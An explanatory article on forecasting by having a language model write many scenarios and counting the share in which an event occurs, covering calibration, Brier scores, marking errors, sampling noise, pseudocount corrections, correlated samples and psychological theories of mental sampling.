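# Forecasting by counting the futures a language model writes

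## How counting generated scenarios is meant to yield a forecast

Scenario counting is a way of forecasting with a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The forecaster has the model write many scenarios, which are separate accounts of how events might unfold up to a given date. The forecaster then counts the scenarios in which a certain event happens and uses their share of the total as the event's probability.

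*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) illustrates its set of 287 test questions for AI forecasters with a yes-or-no question asked as of 1 July 2026: will the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter? By that date the second quarter has ended, but its growth figure is not yet public. A resolution rule names the source that settles the answer, the Office for National Statistics release of 13 August.

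To forecast this by counting, one first gives the model past growth figures, interest rates and the economic news up to 1 July. The model then writes, say, 200 scenarios that run to the middle of August, each in a fresh conversation so that it can't see the earlier ones. People who sketch several futures by hand can have a similar problem, because they may be inclined to spread them evenly over everything possible, however unlikely some of it is. Next, a reader or a second model marks each scenario 1 if growth in it beats 0.6% and 0 otherwise. If 60 scenarios get a 1, the forecast is 60/200, or 30%.

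As a formula:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(s_i), \qquad s_i \sim p_\theta(s \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with the background, $s_i$ is the $i$-th scenario sampled from the model $p_\theta$ given $x$, $g$ is the marking (1 or 0), and $N$ is the number of scenarios.

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, used essentially this formula to estimate how likely each of 28 language models was to choose one action over another in a moral dilemma. They sampled answers from each model and mapped each answer to an action. In principle, the probability of choosing an action can be calculated exactly by adding up the model's probabilities for every possible text that amounts to choosing it. But the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so nobody could list them all, just as nobody could list every possible story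 about a British summer. Some companies also don't give users access to the probabilities. Scherrer and colleagues sampled for both reasons.

### How a language model produces a scenario

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. Two runs on the same prompt can diverge at a single word and go on to describe quite different futures.

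Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At temperature 1 the software samples from them unchanged. At any other temperature $T$ it raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If a story's outcome depends on one token, with 70% on "slowed" and 30% on "quickened", temperature 0.5 lowers the chance of "quickened" to about 16% and temperature 2 raises it to about 40%. Because temperature changes the counts in this way, a count meant to reflect the model's own probabilities calls for temperature 1, which Scherrer and colleagues used.

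Some recent models don't let the forecaster control the temperature. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* page lists it among the settings that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does not support, and according to OpenRouter, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Fable 5.1, users also cannot turn off the model's reasoning before it answers or write the first words of its reply. Both options would be useful to anyone who wanted the model simply to continue a half-written news report.

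Developers first train a network only to predict text, which yields a base model. (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes this convention but uses "base model" for any fixed model whose behaviour one wants to measure.) Post-training, which all the familiar chatbots have gone through, then makes the model follow instructions, please human raters or solve tasks. The difference between base and post-trained models could be large for scenario counting, because text prediction rewards a network for matching how often things occur in its training text, while post-training rewards it for good answers, which need not be typical.

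### What would make 30% a good forecast

The outcome of the growth question cannot show whether 30% was right, because a 30% chance is compatible with growth either beating 0.6% or falling short. Testing the forecaster takes many questions. A forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the events to which they assign 30% happen, about 70% of those to which they assign 70%, and so on. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that an evaluator needs the outcomes of many questions even to tell a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poorly calibrated 60% one.

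A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Imagine 100 questions, half of which turn out "yes", and three people who forecast all of them.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Events that happened | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% on all 100 questions | 50 of 100 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Ben | 90% on 50 questions, 10% on the other 50 | 45 of the first 50, 5 of the other 50 | Yes | 0.09 |
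| Cora | 99% on Ben's first 50, 1% on the other 50 | 45 of the first 50, 5 of the other 50 | No | 0.098 |

Ann's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but uninformative. In *Automated Oracle*, the newsletter writer accelxr says the same of a model that always answers 50%, though such a model is calibrated only where half the events happen. Bosse and colleagues' system settled 1,494 questions as yes or no, and 436 of them came out yes. On that set, always answering 29% would be calibrated but equally uninformative.

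The last column of the table holds the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower is better. The forecast of 30% scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if growth beats 0.6% and (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not. The score is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 30% can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 by reporting 30%, and 0.25 by reporting 50%.

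The Brier score combines calibration with skill at telling likely events from unlikely ones, so Cora scores close to Ben despite being wildly overconfident. Wang and colleagues therefore measure calibration separately. They sort the forecasts into ten bins, find the gap in each bin between the mean forecast and the share of events that happened, and average those gaps. A Brier score also needs a baseline. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) warns that a low score alone does not show how much information a model has drawn from the individual question. Answering 29% to every question in Bosse and colleagues' set would score about 0.21, whereas Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which stated its probabilities directly, scored 0.134.

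### Methods that look similar

The usual way to get a forecast from a language model is to ask it to state a probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) used a typical prompt, which gave the question and told the model to "Reply with exactly one decimal number between 0 and 1". *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes prompts that tell the model to "Imagine different scenarios where the event does or does not occur" and then to give a percentage. That percentage is still a stated probability, because nobody counts the scenarios.

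Forecasters often ask a model for a probability several times and take the mean, as *Future-as-Label* (2026) does for one of its baselines. In the forecasting system behind *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), which produced about thirty runs per event, each run does its own web research, writes three probability estimates from different points of view, combines and criticises them, and arrives at a final figure. Averaging treats the differences between these final figures, such as 0.28 and 0.33, as noise to smooth away. Counting scenarios also uses many samples, but each scenario yields only a 0 or a 1, and the forecast is the share that yield a 1. If all 200 scenarios had the same outcome, the forecast would be 0% or 100%.

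Counting repeated short answers is even closer to counting scenarios, except that the model writes no story. A forecaster asks the model the same question 200 times, has it reply "yes" or "no", and takes the share of "yes" replies as the probability. One-word answers also allow a shortcut. In *Straightforwardly eliciting probabilities from GPT-3*, Sempere read the model's probabilities for the tokens "Yes" and "No" directly instead of repeating the query a hundred times, though in early 2023 he found the resulting forecasts mediocre. This shortcut doesn't work for scenarios, because growth above 0.6% can appear in any number of differently worded stories.

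Some systems weight the futures they generate instead of counting them. *SocialDreamer* (2026), which simulates how other people might respond to a decision, describes both drawing M futures independently and representing the possible futures as one finite set of weighted branches. Its version for fixed, pretrained models uses the weighted set. If the model supplies those weights, the forecast again relies on probabilities the model states, but for smaller events. james-gui's *WorldFork* describes forecasting software that starts one simulation from a document, splits it into N alternate futures, classifies how each one ends and derives a probability distribution from the results. This is close to scenario counting, but the software injects different events into different futures, so the share of futures with each ending depends partly on what it injects.

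Scenario planning, an old practice in business and government, has little in common with this method beyond the word "scenario". Planners write a few contrasting futures so that an organisation can work out how it would cope with each. *The Futures Funnel* describes the exercise as "not about prediction", and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, cites work on foresight as a way to explore multiple plausible futures. Because planners choose scenarios for contrast, four scenarios for the British economy cannot be assumed to have a 25% chance each.

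People have also made forecasts by counting futures they imagined themselves. In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the blogger dynomight forecast how long a task AI systems will be able to complete, measured by the time it takes a human. dynomight extended the existing measurements with 50 hand-drawn curves, each a future that seemed plausible, and counted how many reached a given task length. By 2050, 94% of the curves had reached tasks of one month, 88% tasks of one year and 54% tasks of ten years. Some forecasters say they find it easier to imagine one possible future than to name a probability. Others reply that they couldn't draw a curve without first deciding the probabilities, so the exercise would only turn probabilities into curves and back, with some loss.

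### The argument in four premises

There is some reason to hope that imagining futures is easier for a language model than naming a number, because the model first learned to produce text, and putting a figure on an uncertain event is a more specialised task. But the share of generated stories with a given outcome describes only the model's output. Using that share to forecast British growth requires an argument with four premises.

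1. Each scenario is a random draw from the model's beliefs. If the model gives an event odds of 30%, the event happens in about 30% of the scenarios that the model tends to write.
2. Those beliefs match the world's odds. Events that the model holds to be 30% likely happen about 30% of the time.
3. The marking is correct. The scenarios marked 1 are exactly those in which the event, as the question defines it, happens.
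4. There are enough scenarios, and they are independent of one another, so that the share in the sample lies close to the share in an endless run.

Together these give a calibrated forecast, apart from a small sampling error. "Belief" here is a loose term that means only the odds that training has left in the model and that ideal questioning would bring out. It is debatable whether a model has one such set of odds or several that conflict.

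The premises can fail independently. A model might assign a 30% probability to strong growth but write scenarios in which growth is strong half the time. Another model might write scenarios that match its probabilities exactly, but those probabilities might be wrong. Generating more scenarios would fix neither problem, since it would only measure the wrong share more precisely. More scenarios can, however, capture rare events. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* notes that an event of probability μ appears about once in 1/μ runs. A set of 200 scenarios will therefore probably not include an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

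Failures can also cancel. If a good outcome has a true probability of 30%, a model that estimates 40% may still produce the right forecast if its stories are biased toward bad outcomes. A good score on a handful of questions is therefore weak evidence that any particular premise holds, and weaker evidence that the method would do as well on a different kind of question, where the two errors might not cancel.

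### Marking the scenarios

Marking the scenarios correctly looks routine compared with the other premises, and a forecaster can check the marking by reading. Scherrer and colleagues list a few ways to do it: a rule that matches certain wordings, a clustering method, or another language model with suitable instructions. A matching rule may be enough for short answers, but a free-form story about the economy needs a person or a model to mark it.

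The effect of mistakes is easy to work out. Suppose the event happens in a share $q$ of the scenarios. The marker puts a 1 by mistake on a fraction $a$ of the scenarios in which it does not happen, and a 0 by mistake on a fraction $b$ of those in which it does. The share of 1s to expect is then

$$m = q(1-b) + (1-q)a.$$

With marking error rates of 2% in both directions, a true share of 30% comes out as 30.8%, but a true share of 2% comes out as 3.9%, nearly double. Marking errors therefore distort forecasts of unlikely events the most, and increasing $N$ does not help. A forecaster can estimate $a$ and $b$ by re-marking a random sample of scenarios by hand, then correct the bias with $q = (m-a)/(1-a-b)$. For an unlikely event the sample has to be large, because an error of one percentage point in $a$ shifts the corrected share by about one point, which is half of a true share of 2%.

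The nearest measurement of how often automated markers err concerns real events. In Bosse and colleagues' system, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web to settle each of 1,499 questions, and a fourth, running on Claude Opus 4.5, broke ties. An expert forecaster then settled 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, one in each direction, and two were questions that should have been annulled because the necessary data had not appeared. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The three agents failed to agree on 131 questions, and where two of them formed a majority, the tiebreaker sided with it only 74% of the time. The two agents with identical prompts disagreed 70 times, whereas each disagreed with the differently prompted agent 100 times or slightly more, so a unanimous vote among copies of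 one marker is weaker evidence than it seems.

These figures may not carry over to scenarios. Marking a scenario is easier in that all the evidence is in one short text. But it is harder when that text is vague, because the marker cannot look for a better source, as they could for a real event.

The model may also leave out the detail needed to answer the question. A story about the British summer might describe a modest economic pickup without giving a growth figure. It might put growth at exactly 0.6%, which does not exceed 0.6%. It might give a later, revised figure when the question is about the first estimate. *CruxBench* (2026) offers a rough parallel from real forecasting questions that an automated resolver could not settle. Half of those failures came from data that was unstable, inaccessible or not detailed enough, and another 18% from events or data releases that fell outside the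 time window. Stories are prone to both problems, because they need not include a statistic to one decimal place, and a scenario might end on 1 August, before the first estimate is released.

Suppose that of 200 scenarios, 60 end in yes, 110 end in no, and 30 leave the matter open. If the forecaster counts the open ones as no, the forecast is 30%. If the forecaster drops them, it is 60/170, or about 35%, which assumes they would have split as the others did. That assumption is doubtful if, for instance, scenarios about uneventful quarters tend to leave out the figures that would settle the question. The count alone supports only a range from 30% to 45%. *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, by Wen and Gui, describes a forecasting system that turns an event into weighted, branching timelines, keeps a ledger of how they end, and tracks the open share as "unresolved mass" alongside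 the forecast. Their companion paper, *WorldFork*, pairs the usual scores with audits of that quantity.

It seems better to settle the open scenarios than to argue about whether the denominator should include them. The forecaster can have the model continue each one until the release date, which leaves the earlier part of the story unchanged. Alternatively, the original prompt can require every scenario to end with the official growth figure. This settles nearly all of them, but it also reveals which number is being forecast, and that may influence the story.

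A forecaster who uses a model as the marker may miss scenarios that leave the question open. In Bosse and colleagues' system, the Gemini 3 Pro agents would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. All five annulments came from the tiebreaker. In a sample of 100 questions, the human expert judged that 3 needed annulling, and the system had caught one of them. A marker with the same tendency would give the story with the relieved chancellor a definite 0 or 1. The marking instructions should include an "unsettled" option, and someone should check whether the marker ever uses it.

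Even when a scenario is very detailed, the exact wording of a question can make it hard to decide whether the scenario counts as a yes. In early January 2026, US special forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, had a contract open on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. Quartz reported that the company ruled that the raid did not count, because the contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Many bettors were angry, and President Trump's statement that the US would "run" the country made the ruling look less obvious. A related contract on US forces in Venezuela resolved as yes.

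Suppose that in December 2025 a model had written 200 scenarios, and 40 of them contained this raid. A marker going by the word "invade" would have scored all 40 as 1, while a marker following Polymarket's reading of the contract would have scored them as 0, a difference of 20 percentage points in the forecast from the same scenarios. The marker therefore needs the full resolution rule, but in this case even that would have left room for doubt. According to a news report quoted by Slashdot, the contract was to be settled by "a consensus of credible sources", which few generated stories contain. Forecasting how the bet would pay out would have required scenarios that continued past the raid to the dispute over whether to call it an invasion.

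## How much error the counting itself adds

Even a forecaster who marks every scenario correctly sees only a sample of what the model might write. If strong growth occurs in exactly 30% of the scenarios the model would produce in an endless run, a set of 200 could easily contain 54 or 67 scenarios with strong growth instead of 60. Weather forecasters have studied this kind of error for years because they also forecast by counting. They run a simulation many times and take the share of runs with rain as the chance of rain. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, uses the Brier score to grade such probabilities.

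### The three parts of the expected score

Let $p$ be the event's true chance, $q$ the share of scenarios containing it in an endless run, and $\hat{p}$ the share in a set of $N$ independent scenarios. The outcome $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's error splits into three pieces:

$$\hat{p} - y = (\hat{p} - q) + (q - p) + (p - y)$$

The first and last pieces are pure chance. Each averages zero, and they are independent, since the draw of the scenarios has no effect on the British economy. When one squares the sum and takes the average, the cross terms therefore vanish, which leaves

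$$E\left[(\hat{p}-y)^2\right] = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{N}.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is the uncertainty of the event, which no forecaster can remove without learning more about the world. The term $(q-p)^2$ is the model's error. The last term is the counting noise, the only one of the three that shrinks as $N$ grows. *On the effect of ensemble size* (Ferro, Richardson and Weigel, 2008) gives the same term for weather forecasts, averaged over many occasions.

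If an event has a true chance of 30% but happens in 20% of a model's scenarios, the expected Brier score with 20 scenarios is 0.21 + 0.01 + 0.008 = 0.228. With 200 scenarios it is 0.2208, and no number of scenarios will bring it below 0.22.

Counting noise is largest when $q$ is 50%, and even then it adds only $1/(4N)$ to the score, or 0.00125 for 200 scenarios. That is far less than the gap of more than 0.07 between Gemini 3 Pro and a constant forecast of 29% on Bosse and colleagues' questions. If $q$ equals $p$ on every question, the expected score is $(N+1)/N$ times what it would be with unlimited scenarios. It is twice as high with one scenario, 10% higher with ten, and 1% higher with a hundred.

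A couple of hundred scenarios are thus enough for a good average score, but any single forecast remains fairly rough. A count of 60 in 200 has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, so $q$ could plausibly lie between 24% and 36%. Jacob Bernoulli, one of the founders of probability theory, wanted odds of 1,000 to 1 that an estimate was within two points of the truth. He calculated that this would take more than 25,000 samples (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020, *The Bayesian Sampler*). The modern approximation gives about 6,800 in the worst case.

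Averaging stated probabilities also has diminishing returns. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that the Brier score fell sharply as the number of averaged forecasts rose from one to five, and only modestly more up to fifteen. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), single forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search scored 0.152, and the mean of ten scored 0.142. If the runs were independent, this gain implies that single forecasts typically differed from the average for the same question by about 10 percentage points. A single scenario differs from the average much more, because it can only be a 0 or a 1. For an event that happens in 20% of scenarios, a forecaster would need about 15 scenarios to match the precision of one such stated probability.

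### Events too rare to appear

Counting has the largest relative error for unlikely events. If an event happens in 1% of a model's scenarios, a set of 100 has a $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, chance of containing no instance. It has another 37% chance of containing exactly one, and a 26% chance of containing two or more, which makes the forecast at least double the correct 1%. The forecaster would need about 10,000 scenarios to reduce the standard error to a tenth of that 1%.

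How much a false zero matters depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, forecasting 0% instead of 1% for an event with a 1% chance worsens the expected score by only 0.0001. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a single event that happens after a forecast of 0% makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts were. With 300 questions about events that each have a 1% chance, and 100 scenarios per question, the chance of this happening at least once is about two in three, even for a perfect sampler.

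Safety researchers face the same difficulty when they estimate how often a model will produce some harmful output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a count of zero cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) tests a method that uses weighted samples and measures this failure by the "zero rate", the fraction of runs whose estimate is exactly zero.

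No hits in 100 scenarios is good evidence that $q$ is below about 3%, but it isn't evidence that $q$ is zero.

### Why small counts are overconfident

Forecasts from small counts also tend to be too extreme, even when the sampler is perfect. If every event in a set of questions has a true chance of 30% and each question gets ten scenarios, about 10% of the questions will get a forecast of 50% and about 3% will get a forecast of zero by luck, though 30% of the events in each group will happen.

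Questions differ in their true chances, so a high count is some evidence of a high chance. But luck also tends to have raised the highest counts and lowered the lowest, so high forecasts are too high on average and low ones too low. Ferro and colleagues describe this as overconfidence that small ensembles produce by themselves.

The standard correction combines the count with a prior, which is a distribution describing how common each value of $q$ is before any counting. The convenient choice is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $q^{\alpha-1}(1-q)^{\beta-1}$. The probability of getting $k$ hits in $N$ scenarios is proportional to $q^k(1-q)^{N-k}$. Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, with $\alpha + k$ in place of $\alpha$ and $\beta + N - k$ in place of $\beta$. Its mean is the corrected forecast:

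$$\tilde{p} = \frac{k+\alpha}{N+\alpha+\beta}$$

This is the same as adding $\alpha$ imaginary hits and $\beta$ imaginary misses to the count, hence the name "pseudocounts". Under a uniform prior, where $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and every value of $q$ is equally common, ten hits in ten give an estimate of 11/12, or about 92%. If the true chances in a set of questions are uniform and the sampler is perfect, events with ten hits in ten will happen 11/12 of the time.

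Zhu and colleagues propose that people adjust their own mental samples in this way. Besides the uniform prior, they discuss Jeffreys' prior, which adds half a pseudocount to each side, and Haldane's, which approaches zero pseudocounts and so reproduces the raw share. They also fitted a prior to how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" occur in a large collection of British English, and got 0.27 pseudocounts on each side.

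| Pseudocounts on each side | 10 hits in 10 | 0 hits in 100 | 60 hits in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw share) | 100% | 0% | 30.0% |
| 0.27 (fitted to English phrases) | 97.4% | 0.27% | 30.1% |
| 0.5 (Jeffreys) | 95.5% | 0.50% | 30.1% |
| 1 (uniform) | 91.7% | 0.98% | 30.2% |

The choice of pseudocounts hardly matters with 60 hits in 200 scenarios, but with no hits in 100 it changes the forecast almost fourfold, and we can't tell from the scenarios which forecast is right. Pseudocounts keep the logarithmic score finite. But if the event's true chance is one in a million, a uniform prior will make the forecast after no hits in 100 about ten thousand times too high.

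Equal pseudocounts also pull every forecast toward 50%, which makes little sense when most events in a set don't happen. In Bosse and colleagues' set, 29% did. When none of ten futures contains the event, a prior with a mean of 29% and the same total of two pseudocounts gives a forecast of 4.8%, compared with 8.3% under the uniform prior. Matching the prior's mean to the base rate of similar questions seems the better default when that rate is known.

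Small counts cause a subtler problem when researchers use the Brier score to compare or train samplers. For a given $p$ and $N$, the sampler with the best expected score is the one that minimises $(q-p)^2 + q(1-q)/N$, and the minimum lies at

$$q^* = \frac{2Np-1}{2(N-1)}$$

(or at the nearest possible value, if this falls outside 0 to 1). That equals $p$ only when $p$ is 50%. For a true chance of 25%, the best $q$ is 0 with two scenarios, 0.17 with four and 0.21 with eight. Ferro also reports these values in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*. Training a model on the scores of such small sets would teach it to write scenarios that agree too much. Ferro's version of the score removes the bias by subtracting $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/(N-1)$ from each forecast's result.

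The direction of the bias depends on the score. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) finds that the logarithmic score, applied to small ensembles that forecast a number, favours ensembles that are too spread out. The corrected score is appropriate for judging the model behind a forecast, but the forecast that users will get should be judged by the raw score. *GenCast* leaves out the correction in order to grade an ensemble of a specific size.

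### When scenarios are not independent

Everything so far assumes independent scenarios. If the marks of any two scenarios have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the count's share is $1+(N-1)r$ times larger, so that $N$ scenarios are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

independent ones. The formula comes from survey research, where interviewing five members of one household yields less information than interviewing five strangers. With $r = 0.1$, 100 scenarios are worth about nine. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, stress that the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, here ten, and calculate that the hundredth sample adds less than a hundredth of an independent one. In the earlier example with 20 scenarios, a correlation of 0.1 raises the counting noise from 0.008 to 0.023, and 0.016 of that would remain however many scenarios the model wrote.

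Separate runs on one fixed prompt should have a correlation of zero, because the software makes fresh random draws each time. Bay and Yearick checked this on a log of a small Llama model attempting each of 500 maths problems 256 times in each of five sessions. They estimated the correlation within a problem at 0.0007. If scenarios had the same correlation, 200 of them would give as precise an estimate as about 176 independent ones.

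Scenarios are more strongly correlated when they share something that was itself a matter of chance. Suppose the forecaster has the model summarise the economic news once and pastes that summary into all 200 prompts. If the summary happens to be gloomy, all 200 stories lean toward weak growth, and a second summary might have tilted them the other way. Using several summaries reduces this shared error. If $r$ is 0.1 among scenarios with the same summary and zero otherwise, 100 scenarios split evenly among ten summaries are equivalent to about 53 independent scenarios, compared with about nine if all 100 share one summary.

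Scenarios sampled independently can still be nearly identical if the model's distribution is very narrow, which post-training can encourage. Counting them can therefore give a precise but inaccurate forecast.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, show how much this distinction matters, although they studied repeated short judgments and not scenarios. Seven open-weight models each judged ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between judgments of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. This doesn't contradict Bay and Yearick's 0.0007, because the two studies measured different things. Repeating a question soon shows which way a model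 leans on that item, but it gives much less information about whether the lean is correct, which is what Zhang and Martinez measured.

### Attaching a probability to each scenario

Some forecasting models avoid counting by producing a set of scenarios with a probability for each. Dai, Xu and colleagues do this for numerical series such as electricity use, exchange rates and solar output in *From Samples to Scenarios* (2025), a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR. They object to sampling because sampled futures come without probabilities, a limited sample can miss rare outcomes, and drawing many samples takes a lot of computation. The first objection matters little for a yes-or-no question, where the count supplies the probability, but the other two also apply to counting a language model's futures.

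Their model, TimePrism, is a very simple network with no language model. It splits the recent past into a trend and a seasonal pattern, produces 25 continuations of each, and combines them into 625 scenarios. A separate layer assigns each scenario a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. During training, the software finds the scenario closest to what happened, moves it closer, and raises its probability. It adjusts the others only slightly, which lets scenarios specialise in different futures. In theory, each probability comes to match the chance that the real future will be closer to that scenario than to any other.

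Dai and colleagues compared TimePrism with seven other methods, drawing 100 samples from each of those that use sampling. Their main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a counterpart of the Brier score for numerical forecasts. TimePrism had the best CRPS on four of five datasets and the second best on the fifth. On electricity use, it scored 0.133, compared with 0.232 for the next-best method.

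Eliminating counting noise can explain very little of that gain. By Ferro and colleagues' formula, using 100 draws worsens a perfect sampler's CRPS by about 1%, whereas TimePrism's score on electricity was 43% lower than its best rival's. A version of TimePrism with one scenario, which necessarily has a probability of 100%, beat every rival on solar output and exchange rates. The rivals' distributions must have had errors that more samples would not have fixed. Using many weighted scenarios did help TimePrism, lowering its CRPS on solar output from 0.199 with one scenario to 0.085 with 625.

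Weighted scenarios are attractive for rare events because a single scenario with a weight of 1% can represent a future with a 1% chance, without relying on a random draw to produce it. In Dai and colleagues' checks, the weights were nearly perfectly calibrated on exchange rates and slightly underconfident on solar output. But a future that resembles none of the 625 scenarios gets no weight of its own, and a forecaster who distrusts a weight cannot refine it by drawing more samples.

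The weights also have to be learned from past outcomes. The electricity data cover thousands of hours for 370 customers. A forecaster of British growth has only a few hundred past quarters, and a forecaster of the Caracas raid had almost no comparable cases. If a language model supplied the weights instead, they would again be probabilities stated by the model.

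## The theory that people judge probability by mental sampling

Some psychologists think that people forecast in much the same way, by recalling or imagining a few cases and judging an event's probability by how many contain it. This would settle, at least for people, the argument over whether dynomight could have drawn 50 curves without first deciding the probabilities, because people would imagine the cases first and get the probabilities from them.

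### Judging by ease

The idea goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who proposed in *Availability* (1973) that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this mental shortcut the availability heuristic. It often works, because common things tend to be easier to recall, but other factors also affect ease. For example, words are easier to find by their first letter than by their third. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, yet 105 people favoured first place for most of the letters, and the median guess was that each letter was twice as common in first place.

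People are good at sensing how easily examples will come to mind. In another of the studies, 42 people had seven seconds to look at nine letters and guess how many words they could make from them in two minutes. Across 16 such problems, the average guess had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of words people produced. The mistake about K therefore seems to come from treating ease as frequency, not from misjudging ease.

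Some events have no obvious past cases to recall. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people may judge whether a particular couple will divorce by making up stories that lead to a divorce and seeing how easily those stories come to mind. Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, compared this to running a computer simulation many times to see how often it produces each outcome. One of their examples was the chance that the United States would send troops to secure Saudi Arabia's oilfields within a decade.

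This resembles scenario counting but differs in two ways. The person ends up with a feeling of ease, not a count. Kahneman and Tversky also allowed for simulations with a fixed target, in which a person looks for a path to a chosen outcome. If a forecaster did this with a language model, by asking for 200 stories in which British growth beats 0.6%, the share would be 100% regardless of the probability the model assigns to that outcome.

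An experiment by Kahneman and Tversky suggests that the cases people imagine are far from random draws. Students read about a Mr Jones, who dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car, and completed the sentence "If only...". In one version Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, and 33 students changed the route. In the other he had taken his usual route but left work early, and only 8 changed the route. No student in either group wrote that he would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds sooner. People undid the accident by putting something unusual back to normal, and ignored small arbitrary changes that would have worked just as well. The task was about the past, so the results may have little bearing on forecasts. Kahneman and Tversky expected people to show similar habits when forecasting, such as preferring dramatic turning points to slow change,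 but they had no data on that yet.

### Samples instead of probabilities

Ease is difficult to put into an equation, and later researchers replaced it with sampling. Bayesian models, which assume that the brain combines prior knowledge with new evidence according to the rules of probability, have been very successful in explaining perception, movement and language. Yet people struggle with very simple questions about probability. To explain this, Sanborn and Chater (2016), in *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities*, proposed that the brain can draw samples, among which likely things turn up more often than unlikely ones, and so need not represent or calculate probabilities. Sanborn (2025) was still arguing for this view in a talk with the same title.

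Zhu and colleagues give the example of a visitor to an English village fair who wonders whether a throw will knock a coconut off its stand. The visitor has no stored probability to consult, but can remember earlier throws or picture new ones and use the share of hits as an estimate. A forecaster who can't add up a language model's probabilities over every possible story is in a similar position.

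Drawing Bernoulli's 25,000 samples mentally would be impractical. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) observe that people often seem to decide from one or a few samples, and argue that this can be the best policy when sampling takes time or effort.

In a game where one of two options is right 70% of the time, a player wins £1 for a right choice, loses £1 for a wrong one, and picks whichever option comes up most often among their mental samples. With one sample the player is right 58% of the time, with three samples 61%, and with unlimited samples 70%. If each sample takes a second and acting on a choice takes two seconds, the one-sample player makes 20 choices a minute and gains £3.20 on average, while the three-sample player makes 12 choices and gains about £2.73. If acting took five seconds, the three-sample player would gain slightly more than the one-sample player.

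People behave a little like the one-sample player. In experiments of this kind, they often choose each option about as often as it is right, although they would earn more by always choosing the better one. They favour the better option more strongly when the rewards are higher. As Zhu and colleagues point out, this is what we would expect if higher rewards led people to draw more samples.

However, this argument is about choices, where a player only needs to know which option is more likely, and a very small sample often gets that right. A single sample is a poor basis for stating a probability, because the share of samples in which the event happens can only be 0% or 100%.

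### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu and colleagues' model, the Bayesian sampler, deals with this problem by having people adjust the share. A person draws $N$ mental samples, finds the event in $k$ of them, and applies a Beta prior worth $b$ pseudocounts on each side, so the judgment is $(k+b)/(N+2b)$. If the event has probability $p$ in the person's internal model of the world, the average judgment over many repetitions is

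$$E[\hat{p}] = \frac{N}{N+2b}\,p + \frac{b}{N+2b}.$$

Suppose someone's internal model gives a 15% chance of an early British general election next year, with 5% for each third of the year. It gives a 10% chance that there will be an early election and the government will lose it. Let $b$ be 1, and let the person draw eight samples for a simple question but only three for the question with "and".

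| Event | Internal probability | Samples | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early election | 15% | 8 | 22% |
| No early election | 85% | 8 | 78% |
| Early election between January and April | 5% | 8 | 14% |
| Early election that the government loses | 10% | 3 | 26% |

The first two rows show conservatism, people's well-documented tendency to avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%. The two rows still sum to 100%, as people's average judgments of an event and its opposite generally do.

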